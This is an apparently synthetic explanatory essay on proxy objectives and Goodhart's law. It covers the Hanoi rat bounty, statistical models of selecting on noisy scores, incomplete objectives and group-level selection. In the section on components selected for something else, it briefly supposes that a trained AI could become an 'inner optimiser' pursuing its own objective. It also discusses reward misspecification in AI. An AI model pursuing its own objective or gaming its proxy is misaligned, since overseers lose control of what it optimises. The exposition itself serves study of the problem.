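# Proxy objectives that drift from the goal they were meant to serve: how it happens, with cancer and the tobacco industry as cases

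## Goals, proxies and the parts that pursue them

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that stands in for an outcome that is harder to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and companies use monthly sales as a proxy for long-run profit. In the body, growth factors (chemical signals that prompt a cell to divide) serve as a proxy for a tissue's need for new cells. Proxies usually work well enough, but they start to fail when some part of the system gets better at raising the proxy in ways that don't improve the outcome, or that damage it. Economists, biologists and AI researchers have described this pattern, mostly under different names, the best known being Goodhart's law.

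A bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi is a small, well-documented example. In the 1890s the French administration built modern sewers in the city, and brown rats arriving on ships and trains from China moved in. By 1902 plague was spreading through the region's ports, researchers had recently identified rat fleas as its carrier, and French residents were reporting rats climbing out of their toilets. Michael Vann, the historian who found the episode in a French archive, described what followed to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. The sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike, so the city offered a bounty. The city's daily kill sheets, which run from April to July 1902, start at a few hundred rats a day, often reach 7,000 to 14,000, pass 20,000 on one day and then dwindle to nothing.

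Hanoi paid about a cent for each rat tail. *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018) reports that the city asked for tails because officials did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall. After about three months, officials learned that rats without tails were running around outside Hanoi. Investigators then found rat farms in the suburban villages and a black market that brought in rats from all over northern Vietnam. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) adds that when the city ended the scheme, people released their rats and the rat population surged. Vann mentions no such surge in either interview, so it is less well supported than the farming. Even without a surge, the bounty had gone wrong, because the city was also paying for tails from live rats, farmed rats and rats from other towns, and those payments did not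 reduce Hanoi's rat population.

The *goal* is the outcome by which people judge the system, or the outcome that selection favours as if someone had intended it. In Hanoi, the goal was fewer rats. The *proxy* is the observable signal that stands in for the goal, in this case rat tails. A *component* is a part whose behaviour the proxy shapes, such as a rat catcher. The *overseeing system* is whatever rewards or selects components by the proxy, such as Hanoi's colonial administration. *Decoupling* is a change after which raising the proxy either stops advancing the goal or sets it back.

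John and colleagues call the overseeing system the "regulator" and the component the "agent". Neither has to be a person. Their regulators include markets, brain circuits and populations of peahens. Their agents need not even be active, as long as they can come to show the proxy in more than one way. The cases below follow their analysis.

| Case | Goal | Proxy | Components | Overseeing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
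| Hanoi, 1902 | Fewer rats | Tails delivered | Rat catchers | Colonial administration |
| School testing | Knowledge and skills | Test scores | Teachers, schools | Government, funders |
| A company's sales | Profit | Sales revenue | Sales department | Management |
| Mate choice in peafowl | Fit offspring | Plumage | Peacocks | Peahens |
| Marsupial birth | Fit offspring | Speed to the teat | Newborns | Mother |

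A goal at one level is often a proxy at the next level up. Killing rats was itself a proxy for keeping plague out of Hanoi. By Vann's account, the authorities eventually decided that quarantining the sick and burning their belongings worked better, though these measures angered the population.

### Why proxies are hard to avoid

The administration could have avoided this by paying for a drop in the number of rats instead of for tails. John and colleagues give three reasons why an overseeing system can rarely reward its goal directly.

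The goal is often impossible to observe. Nobody could continuously count the rats in a sewer. Officials could not have used even a full count to decide whom to pay, because it would give one total for the whole city, and a catcher who stayed at home would share the credit with those who worked (economists call this the free-rider problem). Officials needed something they could count for each catcher.

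A perfect proxy would have to score each action by all its later effects on the goal, but nobody can fully predict those effects. In a complex system, that would take something like Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that can compute the whole future from the present. Whoever chose rat tails as the proxy would have had to foresee that villagers would start breeding rats.

To choose, an overseeing system also has to rank its options. If it must pick the better of any two options consistently, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, it will choose as if each option had a single score. That score may summarize a lot of information, but one number can't always capture a goal such as a good education.

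The need to rank options seems a weaker reason than the limits on observation and prediction. Consistent choice implies that some scale exists, but not that the scale is bad, and an overseer who could observe and predict everything might simply rank options by the goal. When the overseer has missed something, though, ranking hides the gap by reducing each option to a single figure.

Needing a proxy also doesn't mean having to attach large rewards to it. Economists once puzzled over why so many firms pay fixed wages when they could pay by measured performance. John and colleagues take from that literature the answer that performance pay risks distortion, so the worse the proxy captures the goal, the less pay should depend on it.

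### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Modern statements of the problem date from the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any regular pattern in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control events. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him calling it "a throwaway line in a speech" that is better known than his hundreds of serious articles. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. Her wording makes a stronger claim than Goodhart's because it omits "tend to".

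The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point. He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. His example, from 1976, was achievement tests, which can be good indicators while teachers aim at general competence. Once teachers aim at scores, the scores no longer indicate much and the teaching gets worse. Campbell's argument therefore covers harm to the thing measured, as well as the loss of a useful instrument that Goodhart's sentence describes.

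*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, is the standard text in management. It opens by observing that most organisms, "monkeys, rats, or human beings", try to find out which activities earn rewards and then do those, or pretend to, and neglect nearly everything else. On this view, when workers behave badly, it is mostly because their rewards are badly designed.

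### Three routes to decoupling

Kerr and Goodhart describe slightly different failures. Kerr's manager rewards the wrong thing from the start, while Goodhart's central banker starts with a sound regularity that breaks down when the banker uses it to steer policy. It helps to separate three routes to failure, because their remedies differ. Incentives or blind selection can drive any of the three.

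A proxy can fail because it was badly chosen, even when it is pursued faithfully. The Lincoln Electric Company once paid its typists by the keystroke, and John and colleagues retell the report that typists spent their lunch hours tapping a single key to earn more. Something similar happens without any planning in the Virginia opossum, which bears more young than it has teats. In 1920 an observer watched 18 newborns reach the pouch and compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues suggest that this race lets the mother test the quality of her young. If so, the test is flawed, because a weak newborn that has put its growth into its forearms will beat a healthier one that has grown evenly. Marsupials are in fact born with exceptionally strong forearms.

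A good proxy can fail when circumstances change, even if the proxy itself stays the same. For example, a firm might pay its sales staff by the number of telephone calls they make because calls reliably lead to sales. If customers then move online, staff will keep making more calls to earn a bigger bonus, but sales won't rise. Preferences shaped by natural selection can fail in the same way. Sweetness was a decent guide to energy-rich food while the molecules that fit the sweet receptor were mostly sugars. Aspartame also fits the receptor and tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar, but it supplies very little energy. John and colleagues argue more generally that a proxy reflects a finite set of past environments, while the possible future ones are unlimited.

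Pressure on a proxy can also cause the change that makes it unreliable. In Hanoi, a severed tail was fair evidence of a dead rat only while nobody had a reason to cut tails off live ones. The line between a bad proxy and a good one that later fails is therefore blurry, and Hanoi is a borderline case.

**A component can come to be selected for something other than the proxy.** A purchasing clerk whose employer pays a bonus for low prices might start taking a larger commission from one supplier. The bonus still exists, but it no longer guides the clerk's choices. In biology, most genes spread by helping their carrier reproduce, but stretches of DNA called selfish genetic elements can spread without helping, because they end up in a disproportionate share of the carrier's offspring. There is a similar worry that a trained AI system could become an "inner optimiser" that searches for ways to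 reach an objective of its own. Improving the proxy does little good in these cases because it no longer determines whether the component succeeds. Fixing the problem requires removing the rival source of success or making the component depend on the whole again.

Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* quotes Vann calling the Hanoi affair a story of "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful". That is fair to the rat farmers, but the opossums did not outsmart their mothers. The cases share a process that tries out variants and keeps those that raise the proxy. Villagers think of the variants, while in an animal population they arise by mutation and are kept through differences in survival. Either process tends to find ways of raising the proxy that take little effort or energy, and these often skip the part that served the goal.

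John and colleagues name two conditions for a pressure towards failure, neither of which requires a mind. Scoring well on the proxy must have consequences for the component, and the system must be complex enough that some causes raise the proxy without raising the goal to match. They expect the danger to grow with complexity but say that this still needs rigorous testing, though formal results exist for simplified cases. Pressure does not guarantee failure, because an overseeing system can revise its proxies and can itself be under pressure from above. Intention can still make failure happen faster, since a person may see the loophole on the day the bounty is announced, while a population has to wait for the right mutation.

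### Whose goal has failed

A sceptic may object that this vocabulary assumes, without showing, that the systems it describes have goals. Governments have goals, but cells and natural selection do not, and a market is only a large number of people trading. If nothing in a system has a goal, nothing in it can fail, and "decoupling" is an observer's interpretation of events.

Biologists' standard reply is teleonomy, which means describing a system as if it had a goal because the description is short and predicts well, without claiming that anyone has the goal in mind. For example, a peahen picks mates as if to maximise the fitness of her chicks. The literal version is that peahens with certain preferences left more surviving descendants, so those preferences are now common. As-if descriptions are harmless as long as somebody could supply the literal version. John and colleagues defend their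 own language this way, as useful and concise, and take no position on what goals ultimately are.

The reply works better for bodies than for markets. A body's as-if goals come from a long history in which bodies with cooperative cells out-reproduced bodies without them. No comparable history of selection among whole markets supports the idea that markets exist for human welfare. People apply that standard to markets, and they disagree about it. John and colleagues accept that in markets and in academia the goal is hard to define and may be a social agreement that keeps changing. Someone who says that a market has failed is judging it by a standard of their own, and should say what that standard is.

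Anyone who claims that a proxy has failed must therefore name whose goal it failed. The bounty failed the administration, but it was profitable for a village rat farmer while it lasted. Aspartame defeats the evolved function of a taste receptor, but it suits the dieter who chose it for that reason. Without this rule, the idea of proxy failure becomes too easy to confirm, because anyone free to pick the goal afterwards can find a failure almost anywhere.

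Naming the person is not always enough, because one person can want incompatible things. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that an addict's drug-taking reflects the addict's preferences, which rules out failure by definition. George Ainslie, in a commentary on John and colleagues, proposes defining a goal as an objective that outlasts temporary preferences, so a passing craving does not count. That seems closer to how most people judge addiction, though someone still has to decide which preferences are temporary. The choice of definition matters a great deal for cigarettes, because many smokers keep buying them while wishing they could stop.

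This report uses cancer as its main biological case because cancer involves no intention. Cells compete inside a body that depends on their restraint, and their mutations record how the competition went. The tobacco industry is the main social case because people acted deliberately throughout, and profits still grew for decades while cigarettes killed customers.

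## Why pushing on a proxy weakens its link to the goal

Hanoi's bounty failed because people changed what they did to collect it. Many proxies get worse under pressure even when nobody cheats, and some get worse when the only change is which cases somebody picks. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a process searches for, or selects, whatever scores highest on the proxy. An employer who hires only the top exam scorer out of 10,000 applicants applies much more of it than one who interviews the top-scoring half.

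The damage depends on the kind of error in the proxy. With some errors, an overseeing system keeps making progress toward the goal however strongly it selects on the proxy. With other errors, the gains shrink to nothing as selection gets stronger, or the system does worse than random choice.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can break its statistical relationship with the goal.

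The mechanism Manheim and Garrabrant call *regressional* requires only an imperfect measure. Selecting for a high score also selects for whatever else raises the score. Height helps in basketball, for example, but *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the classification, gives the best player's height as only 6 feet 3 inches. A random seven-footer in their twenties would probably play worse. Manheim and Garrabrant think this mechanism is unavoidable because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal somewhere among the highest scores.

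In the *extremal* mechanism, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A wind gauge may read correctly up to the speed it was designed for and too low beyond that, so anyone who predicts storm damage from its readings will underestimate the damage from the worst storms. Similar errors can occur even when the measurements are accurate. A straight line fitted to a gentle curve predicts well in the middle of the data and badly at the ends, and selecting for extreme scores means relying on its predictions at the ends.

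*Causal* failures come from the overseeing system's own actions. If a planner fills a windy valley with windmills, they will slow the wind, so the old wind measurements will no longer predict how much power the windmills produce. The crudest case is a teacher who raises the class's marks by altering the mark book.

*Adversarial* failures involve somebody else with different aims. The standard example is a bounty on cobras in colonial India, which people "supposedly", as Manheim and Garrabrant write, collected by breeding cobras. The rat farms outside Hanoi are a better-documented case of the same behavior.

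These categories overlap. A rat catcher who cut the tail off a live rat was an adversary, but he also raised the proxy directly, as the teacher with the mark book does. A more useful division may be between the regressional and extremal mechanisms, which can operate when an overseer only picks from what already exists, and the other two, which require somebody to change the system.

Tall people are better at basketball than short people, so a coach who selects for height still gets a better team than one who picks names at random. One could therefore doubt that the regressional mechanism belongs on the list. Whether this kind of selection can go badly wrong depends on how the errors are distributed.

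### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose an exam score is the sum of a candidate's ability and luck, which are independent of each other. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a candidate scores 4, the best estimate of their ability is 2, because ability and luck have the same distribution and so each accounts for half of the score on average. If luck varied less than ability, ability would account for more than half.

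A stricter pass mark always raises the average ability of those who pass, though only by half as much as it raises their average score. The top 1% of scorers have an average score of about 3.77 and an average ability of about 1.88. For the top 0.01%, the averages are 5.60 and 2.80. An examiner who could see ability directly would do better, since the top 1% and 0.01% by ability have average abilities of 2.67 and 3.96.

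A score can be a good way to select the top candidates even if it ranks them poorly against each other. Everyone in the top 0.01% has nearly the same score, so the small differences between their scores reveal little about their abilities, which still vary a good deal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that, for normal distributions, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If luck has a tenth of the spread of ability, their rough formula implies that the correlation holds up until the examiner is selecting about one candidate in five billion trillion.

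The normal distribution is a favorable assumption, however, because its tails are thin. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the same model, notes that if a value lies at least four standard deviations above the mean, the chance that it lies at least five above is under 1%. Enormous luck is so rare that a very high score usually comes from a fair amount of both luck and ability.

Many real quantities, such as financial returns, have *heavy tails*, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, if the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^-2.5, a value that has reached 4 has a 57% chance of reaching 5. When luck has heavy tails, the most likely explanation for an extraordinary score is one extraordinary piece of luck, with ability contributing very little.

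In a crude example, half of the candidates for a job can do it and half can't. An exam gives 1 point to those who can and 0 to those who can't, but a marking error adds between 10 and 1,000 points to one exam in a hundred, chosen at random. If an employer hires everyone with at least 1 point, 99% of those hired can do the job. Raising the cutoff to more than 500 points leaves only people whose exams were mismarked, and half of them can do the job, the same share as among all the candidates.

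El-Mhamdi and Hoang found this rise and fall in a more realistic model. They drew the goal uniformly between 0 and 1 and added power-law noise with only 1/256 of the goal's spread. As the score threshold rises, the expected goal of the selected candidates climbs from 0.5, then drops sharply back towards 0.5. During the drop, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. This happens because power-law noise that exceeds a high level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. A weak candidate needs more noise than a strong one to reach the threshold, so it tends to overshoot by more, and the highest scores in the selected group belong disproportionately to weaker candidates.

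*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both outcomes for independent noise. If the noise has a heavy, reasonably regular tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, then as the threshold rises, the expected goal returns to what its average would be without selection. If the noise has a tail thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit. Exponential noise is the boundary case. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's version, with the goal again between 0 and 1, the expected goal rises to a plateau.

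When the goal has a heavy tail too, the heavier of the two tails eventually dominates, but this can require extremely strict selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried power laws for both goal and noise, with the noise heavier-tailed but again only 1/256 as spread out. The trouble began only when they selected about one case in four million. This result should temper the same paper's rule of thumb, which is to avoid selecting a fraction smaller than the ratio of noise to goal. Under that rule, selection should be no stricter than about the top half for a proxy with a correlation of 0.9, and no stricter than the top 14% even for a correlation of 0.99. The rule suits a goal with a ceiling and noise without one, but applying it generally would rule out a great deal of harmless selection.

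Independent noise cannot give the selected group a lower average ability than a random group, however heavy the noise's tail. A candidate with an ability of 3 needs less luck to reach any given pass mark than a candidate with an ability of 1. Both draw their luck from the same distribution, so the abler candidate is at least as likely to pass. The average ability of those who pass therefore can't fall below the average for all candidates. At worst, the examiner wastes the effort of selecting and misses whatever improvement a lower pass mark would have brought.

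### When the errors favour bad outcomes

An overseer does worse than choosing at random only when the proxy's errors favor options that serve the goal poorly. In the earlier exam example, this could happen if only incapable candidates got the extra points, perhaps because only they have a reason to tamper with their papers. If one in fifty of them does so, a pass mark of 1 still yields a pool that is 98% capable, but a pass mark of 10 yields a pool with no capable people.

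Dependence between a proxy's error and the goal seems much more common than independence. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects to the essay's assumption of independence because a proxy usually fails by behaving differently in unfamiliar conditions. For instance, smiles on human-looking faces are a sign of happy people until the world contains far more human-looking dummies than humans. The essay concedes that independence fails in practice, since more complicated plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to judge. Dependence can also help, since some very good work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check.

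Selecting on a proxy can favor bad candidates even when its errors don't help them on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. Only the tail differs, and it gets heavier as the goal gets worse. As selection tightens, the expected goal value of the selected candidates falls without limit. Checking the mean and variance of the error at every level of the goal would not reveal this problem.

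Thin tails are no guarantee either. Kwa and colleagues consider a normally distributed goal and a measure that is exact except when the goal lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with a larger spread than the goal. Noise then produces very high scores far more often than real quality does, so nearly all of the top scorers come from the mediocre middle. The expected goal can never rise much above 1, however strict the selection. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but the thin tail of the noise favours the upper edge of the middle band, which makes it 1.)

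*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines two kinds of dependence between the goal and the noise. In the first, they are jointly normal. The expected goal stays proportional to the score, so a proxy that correlates positively with the goal across the whole population remains useful among the highest scores. In the second, the goal can't fall below zero, and the noise is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. The expected goal then approaches zero as the selection threshold rises, and it falls faster when the noise has a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter with one tail setting and to an eighth with a lighter one. This happens because a lighter tail makes very large noise rarer, so when it does occur, it is stronger evidence of a very low goal.

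The two papers use *weak* and *strong* differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation among top scorers. They call the effect weak if the correlation falls to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it turns negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi look mainly at the goal itself. They call the effect *benign* if the correlation vanishes but the goal still approaches its maximum, weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum.

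| Noise | Expected goal under ever stricter selection | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, normal (normal goal) | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Independent, exponential (goal between 0 and 1) | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Independent, power law (goal between 0 and 1) | Rises, then returns to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Heavy-tailed, with the largest errors where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum, or without limit | Strong | Strong |

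*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that, for goals as complicated as human preferences, nobody can find out which row applies before pushing hard on the proxy. Working out the tail of the error would require a mathematical description of the goal, and anyone who had one would not need the proxy. The paper also treats the strong form as the plausible default for general-purpose AI systems. The first claim seems right, at least for the far tail, where there are few cases to learn from. The second needs some reason to expect the largest errors to go with the worst outcomes, such as competition for limited resources.

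### What the proxy leaves out

Raising a proxy often uses up time, money or attention that would otherwise have gone to something the proxy doesn't count. The exam had no such tradeoff, since nobody had to give up ability to be lucky. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the tradeoff with a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective, but the mathematics applies equally to a manager and a sales department.

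A list of numbers describes the state of the world, with one number for each feature that somebody cares about. More of any feature is better, other things equal. But increasing a feature takes resources, and the total is fixed, so at some point increasing one feature requires reducing another. Each feature has a minimum value. The proxy includes only some of the features.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimising such a proxy settles into a final state, every feature the proxy ignores is at its lowest possible value in that state. To see why, suppose some ignored feature were still above that value. Cutting it slightly would free some of the budget without lowering the proxy, and using that budget to increase a counted feature would raise the proxy. The state would therefore not have been the best one for the proxy.

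Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. Each feature is measured as a number, and the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each feature. The designers use revenue and engagement quality as the proxy because those are the easiest to measure. If no feature can fall below zero, optimisation ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, overall value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, and it eventually fell whichever pair of features served as the proxy.

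Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a smaller example that readers can work through by hand. It has two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Value is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and the budget requires that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Because y is hard to measure, somebody maximises x alone, starting from x = y = 3. The table follows one possible path, on which the optimiser uses up the spare budget before it starts cutting y.

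| x (the proxy) | y | 2ˣ + 2ʸ | Value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

The proxy improves at every step, but value improves only while there is spare budget, and then falls well below where it began. Each unit of y given up also adds less x than the one before, from 0.42 for the first unit to only 0.08 for the last. The optimiser still makes these trades because the proxy doesn't include y.

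This example also has the kind of dependence that makes selection harmful. The proxy is x and the true value is x + y, so the proxy's error is −y, which is largest where y is lowest. The budget makes the errors largest where the damage is greatest, even if nobody tampers with anything.

The same theorem covers a proxy that merely correlates with the goal. Suppose people care only about x and use y as the proxy because the two have usually gone together. If x and y draw on the same budget, maximising y eventually reduces x to its minimum, whatever the correlation was beforehand. Neth suggests this is why correlations so often disappear when people optimise for a proxy.

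Driving the ignored features to their floors isn't always bad. If value were x + 2y and the budget were x + y ≤ 5, the best choice would be to put everything into y, and optimising a proxy that counted only y would lead to that choice. To show harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore needed a further condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that, if the floors are ignored, the set of states that are within budget and reach a given level of value is closed and bounded, whatever the level. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either over budget or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can push value below any level, provided that the floor of an ignored feature is low enough. In Neth's example, if y could go down to −10, x would end at only 4.32 and value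 at −5.68.

Neth has two objections to Compactness as an account of when proxies fail. The first is that it guarantees a loss only if the floors are low enough, and in the actual world they may not be. Suppose that x and y both start at 2 instead of 3. Compactness still holds, because the budget and the values are the same. Maximising x again ends at a value of 4.25, but value started at 4, so the optimiser has made things slightly better because the floor stopped the damage.

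The other objection is that Compactness excludes every case in which value has a lower limit. Neth passes x + y from the same example through an S-shaped curve, so that value always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, and maximising x still ends in the corner, far from the best state, even though Compactness no longer holds. This seems decisive against Compactness as a general explanation of the failure. The objection is weaker against the original theorem, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell were asking when losses can grow without limit, and they can't if value has a lower limit.

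Neth proposes two conditions to replace it:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every affordable state where value is as high as possible, at least one feature that the proxy ignores is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some ignored feature is above its floor at the start, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the start.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state, and if Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually leads to something worse than leaving things alone. Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, because the best state has y at 3.32. Only the higher one satisfies Actual Balance, because the best possible outcome with y at zero is 4.25, which is worse than 6 but better than 4.

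Actual Balance is nearly circular. The ignored features all end at their floors, so requiring such states to be worse than the start is almost the same as requiring the optimisation to end badly. It is still useful, because people can often judge whether it holds without being able to measure the goal. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Nobody there can put a number on a paper's significance, but most of them could say whether they would accept papers of no significance at all in exchange for a much longer list. If they wouldn't, they should expect that pushing the publication count far enough will leave them worse off than when they started.

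Neth also uses the example to measure the size of the failure. Maximising x leaves true value about 2.4 below the best possible state, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 in value to measure and maximise true value instead. Compared with the status quo, maximising x loses 1.75 from the higher starting point and gains 0.25 from the lower one. The two comparisons can disagree, because a proxy can be well worth using compared with doing nothing and still miss most of the possible gain.

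All of these results concern where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes to get there. An overseer may get years of real improvement before the decline, or none. The model also assumes that the optimiser controls everything and can always move resources out of the ignored features. A sales department can neglect customer service, but it probably can't spend the factory's maintenance budget on advertising. Barriers like that keep some ignored features from falling to their minimum.

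### What makes failure more likely

Stronger pressure on a proxy raises the risk only when the proxy has the wrong kind of error. Selecting the top 0.01% did no harm in the normal exam, but in the exam with marking errors it would have returned candidates no better than those picked at random. An overseer seldom knows which kind of error its proxy has, so the strength of the pressure is often the only part of the problem it can control. Neth expects AI systems to be especially exposed because developers train them under heavy pressure and then deploy them very widely.

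How easily the proxy can be raised without serving the goal matters as much. Selection tends to favour whichever part of the score is easier to raise. In the statistical model, this is the part with the heavier tail, where each extra unit requires less selection. In a department, it may mean splitting one good paper into three thin ones, which takes a week, instead of doing the research for two more, which takes a year. An easy way to raise the proxy does little harm if it leaves the goal unaffected, as a fad for longer bibliographies would. The worst case in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is an optimiser that destroys a great deal of something the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in something it includes. They showed that if the proxy permits such trades, the only safe course is to turn the optimiser off immediately.

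When harm is delayed or hidden, an overseer loses the warning they would otherwise get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a website whose users gradually come to prefer whatever they have already seen. To choose among 100,000 versions of the recommendation algorithm, they used a test that measured the users' original tastes correctly but underestimated how easily those tastes would shift. Although test scores and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, the version that did best on the test scored 61,099 there and only 986 on true satisfaction. Another version would have scored 56,539 on true satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't claim that such a simple simulation is compelling evidence about real websites, but it shows how a small mistake about slow effects can go unnoticed in a test that looks sound.

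Slow harm is also hard to trace to its cause. Neth notes that value may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster or someone else's interference, while the proxy is still helping. A general improvement can also hide the damage a failing proxy is doing. An overseer who watches only whether things are getting better or worse can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whether to keep pushing on the proxy.

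## Parts that are selected for their own success

An examiner still decides who passes, even when the exam is noisy. Some components escape that kind of control because they can multiply, or keep their place, without scoring well on the proxy. For example, managers can win promotion under rules they wrote themselves, and selfish genetic elements can spread without helping the animal that carries them.

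Biologists analyse this by *level of selection*, the kind of unit (gene, cell, organism, group) whose differences in survival or copying drive a change. Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. In 1972 George Price published an equation that separates their contributions.

### Selection between groups and within them

Imagine a population split into groups of equal size. In each group, some individuals cooperate and the rest, the defectors, enjoy the benefits without contributing. Let p be the share of cooperators in a group, and let w be the group's growth relative to the average, so that a group with w = 1.2 leaves 20% more offspring than average. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives the equation for this case:

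Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

The left side is the change in the cooperators' overall share from one generation to the next. The first term on the right measures selection between groups. It is the covariance between a group's growth and its share of cooperators, so it is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster. The second term measures selection within groups. It is the average change in the cooperators' share inside each group, weighted toward faster-growing groups.

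A group's weight in the next generation is proportional to w, and its share of cooperators becomes p + Δp, so the new overall share is the average of w(p + Δp). Subtracting the old average of p gives the two terms above, because w averages 1.

For example, one group of 100 might have 80 cooperators and another might have 20. If p is the fraction of cooperators in a group, each defector leaves 1 + 2p offspring and each cooperator leaves 0.8 + 2p. Everyone in a group benefits equally from its cooperators, but cooperating reduces a cooperator's own offspring by 0.2.

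| | Cooperators before | Cooperators' offspring | Defectors' offspring | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 80 × 2.4 = 192 | 20 × 2.6 = 52 | 78.7% |
| Group B | 20% | 20 × 1.2 = 24 | 80 × 1.4 = 112 | 17.6% |
| Both | 50% | 216 | 164 | 56.8% |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. This happens because group A grows to 244 members and group B only to 136. In the Price equation, selection between groups adds 8.5 percentage points to the cooperators' share, and selection within groups subtracts 1.7.

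The Price equation is true of any population, which some critics see as a weakness. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called it the equivalent of a tautology. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one goal more than the opponent. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, replies that he had called it a mathematical tautology himself, but that restating a quantity in another form can reveal relations that were hard to see. That seems right, but the equation takes the growth rates as given. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) argues that it therefore can't explain what keeps cooperators together.

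The first term can be positive even if living in groups makes no difference. If tall people had more children wherever they lived, villages with many tall people would grow faster, so the first term would be positive. The second term would be positive too. We can tell that the levels conflict in the example because the two terms have opposite signs.

**If the groups never re-form, the cooperators' gain is temporary.** Suppose both groups keep growing under the same rules, with nobody moving between them. The cooperators' overall share climbs to 70% after five generations, mainly because group A by then makes up 96% of the population. After that, differences between the groups can add little to the cooperators' share, while defectors keep gaining inside group A. The cooperators' share is back below 50% by the sixteenth generation, and by the thirtieth it is about 13% and still falling.

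*How to Measure Group Selection in Real-world Populations* (Powers, Heys and Watson, 2012) reports a similar rise and fall in a simulation of bacteria on a surface. The simulation started with 150 cooperators and 150 selfish cells, scattered at random. Cooperators helped any cell within a certain distance. Offspring settled near their parents, so clusters formed. The cooperators' overall share fell for about six generations, rose until the fourteenth and then fell again. When the benefit reached every cell on the surface equally, the cooperators' share only declined. Cooperation lasted when the simulation scattered all the cells every 14 generations and let new clusters form.

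Mixing helps only if the new groups differ from one another. If the 380 offspring in the two-group example formed groups that each had 56.8% cooperators, the first term would be zero, leaving only the loss within groups. Drawing new groups of 100 at random each generation would help little more, because nearly all of them would have close to the average share of cooperators. Under these rules, if groups are mixed at random every generation, cooperators gain only when the groups have fewer than ten members. In a group that small, a cooperator gets more back from its own contribution than the 0.2 it gives up.

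Starting each group from a single founder creates the largest differences between groups. Most animal bodies start this way, from one fertilised cell. Powers and colleagues describe this bottleneck as a natural counterpart of their mixing step. A lineage of cells that defects later, as in cancer, usually dies with the body.

### Genes that bias their own inheritance

A body is a group of genes as well as a group of cells. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs, normally puts each copy into half of them. In *meiotic drive*, a selfish genetic element gets into more than half.

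A gene that spreads while harming its carrier is probably the clearest real case of a part succeeding at the expense of the whole. No intent is involved, and geneticists can measure both the gene's gain and the carrier's loss by counting offspring.

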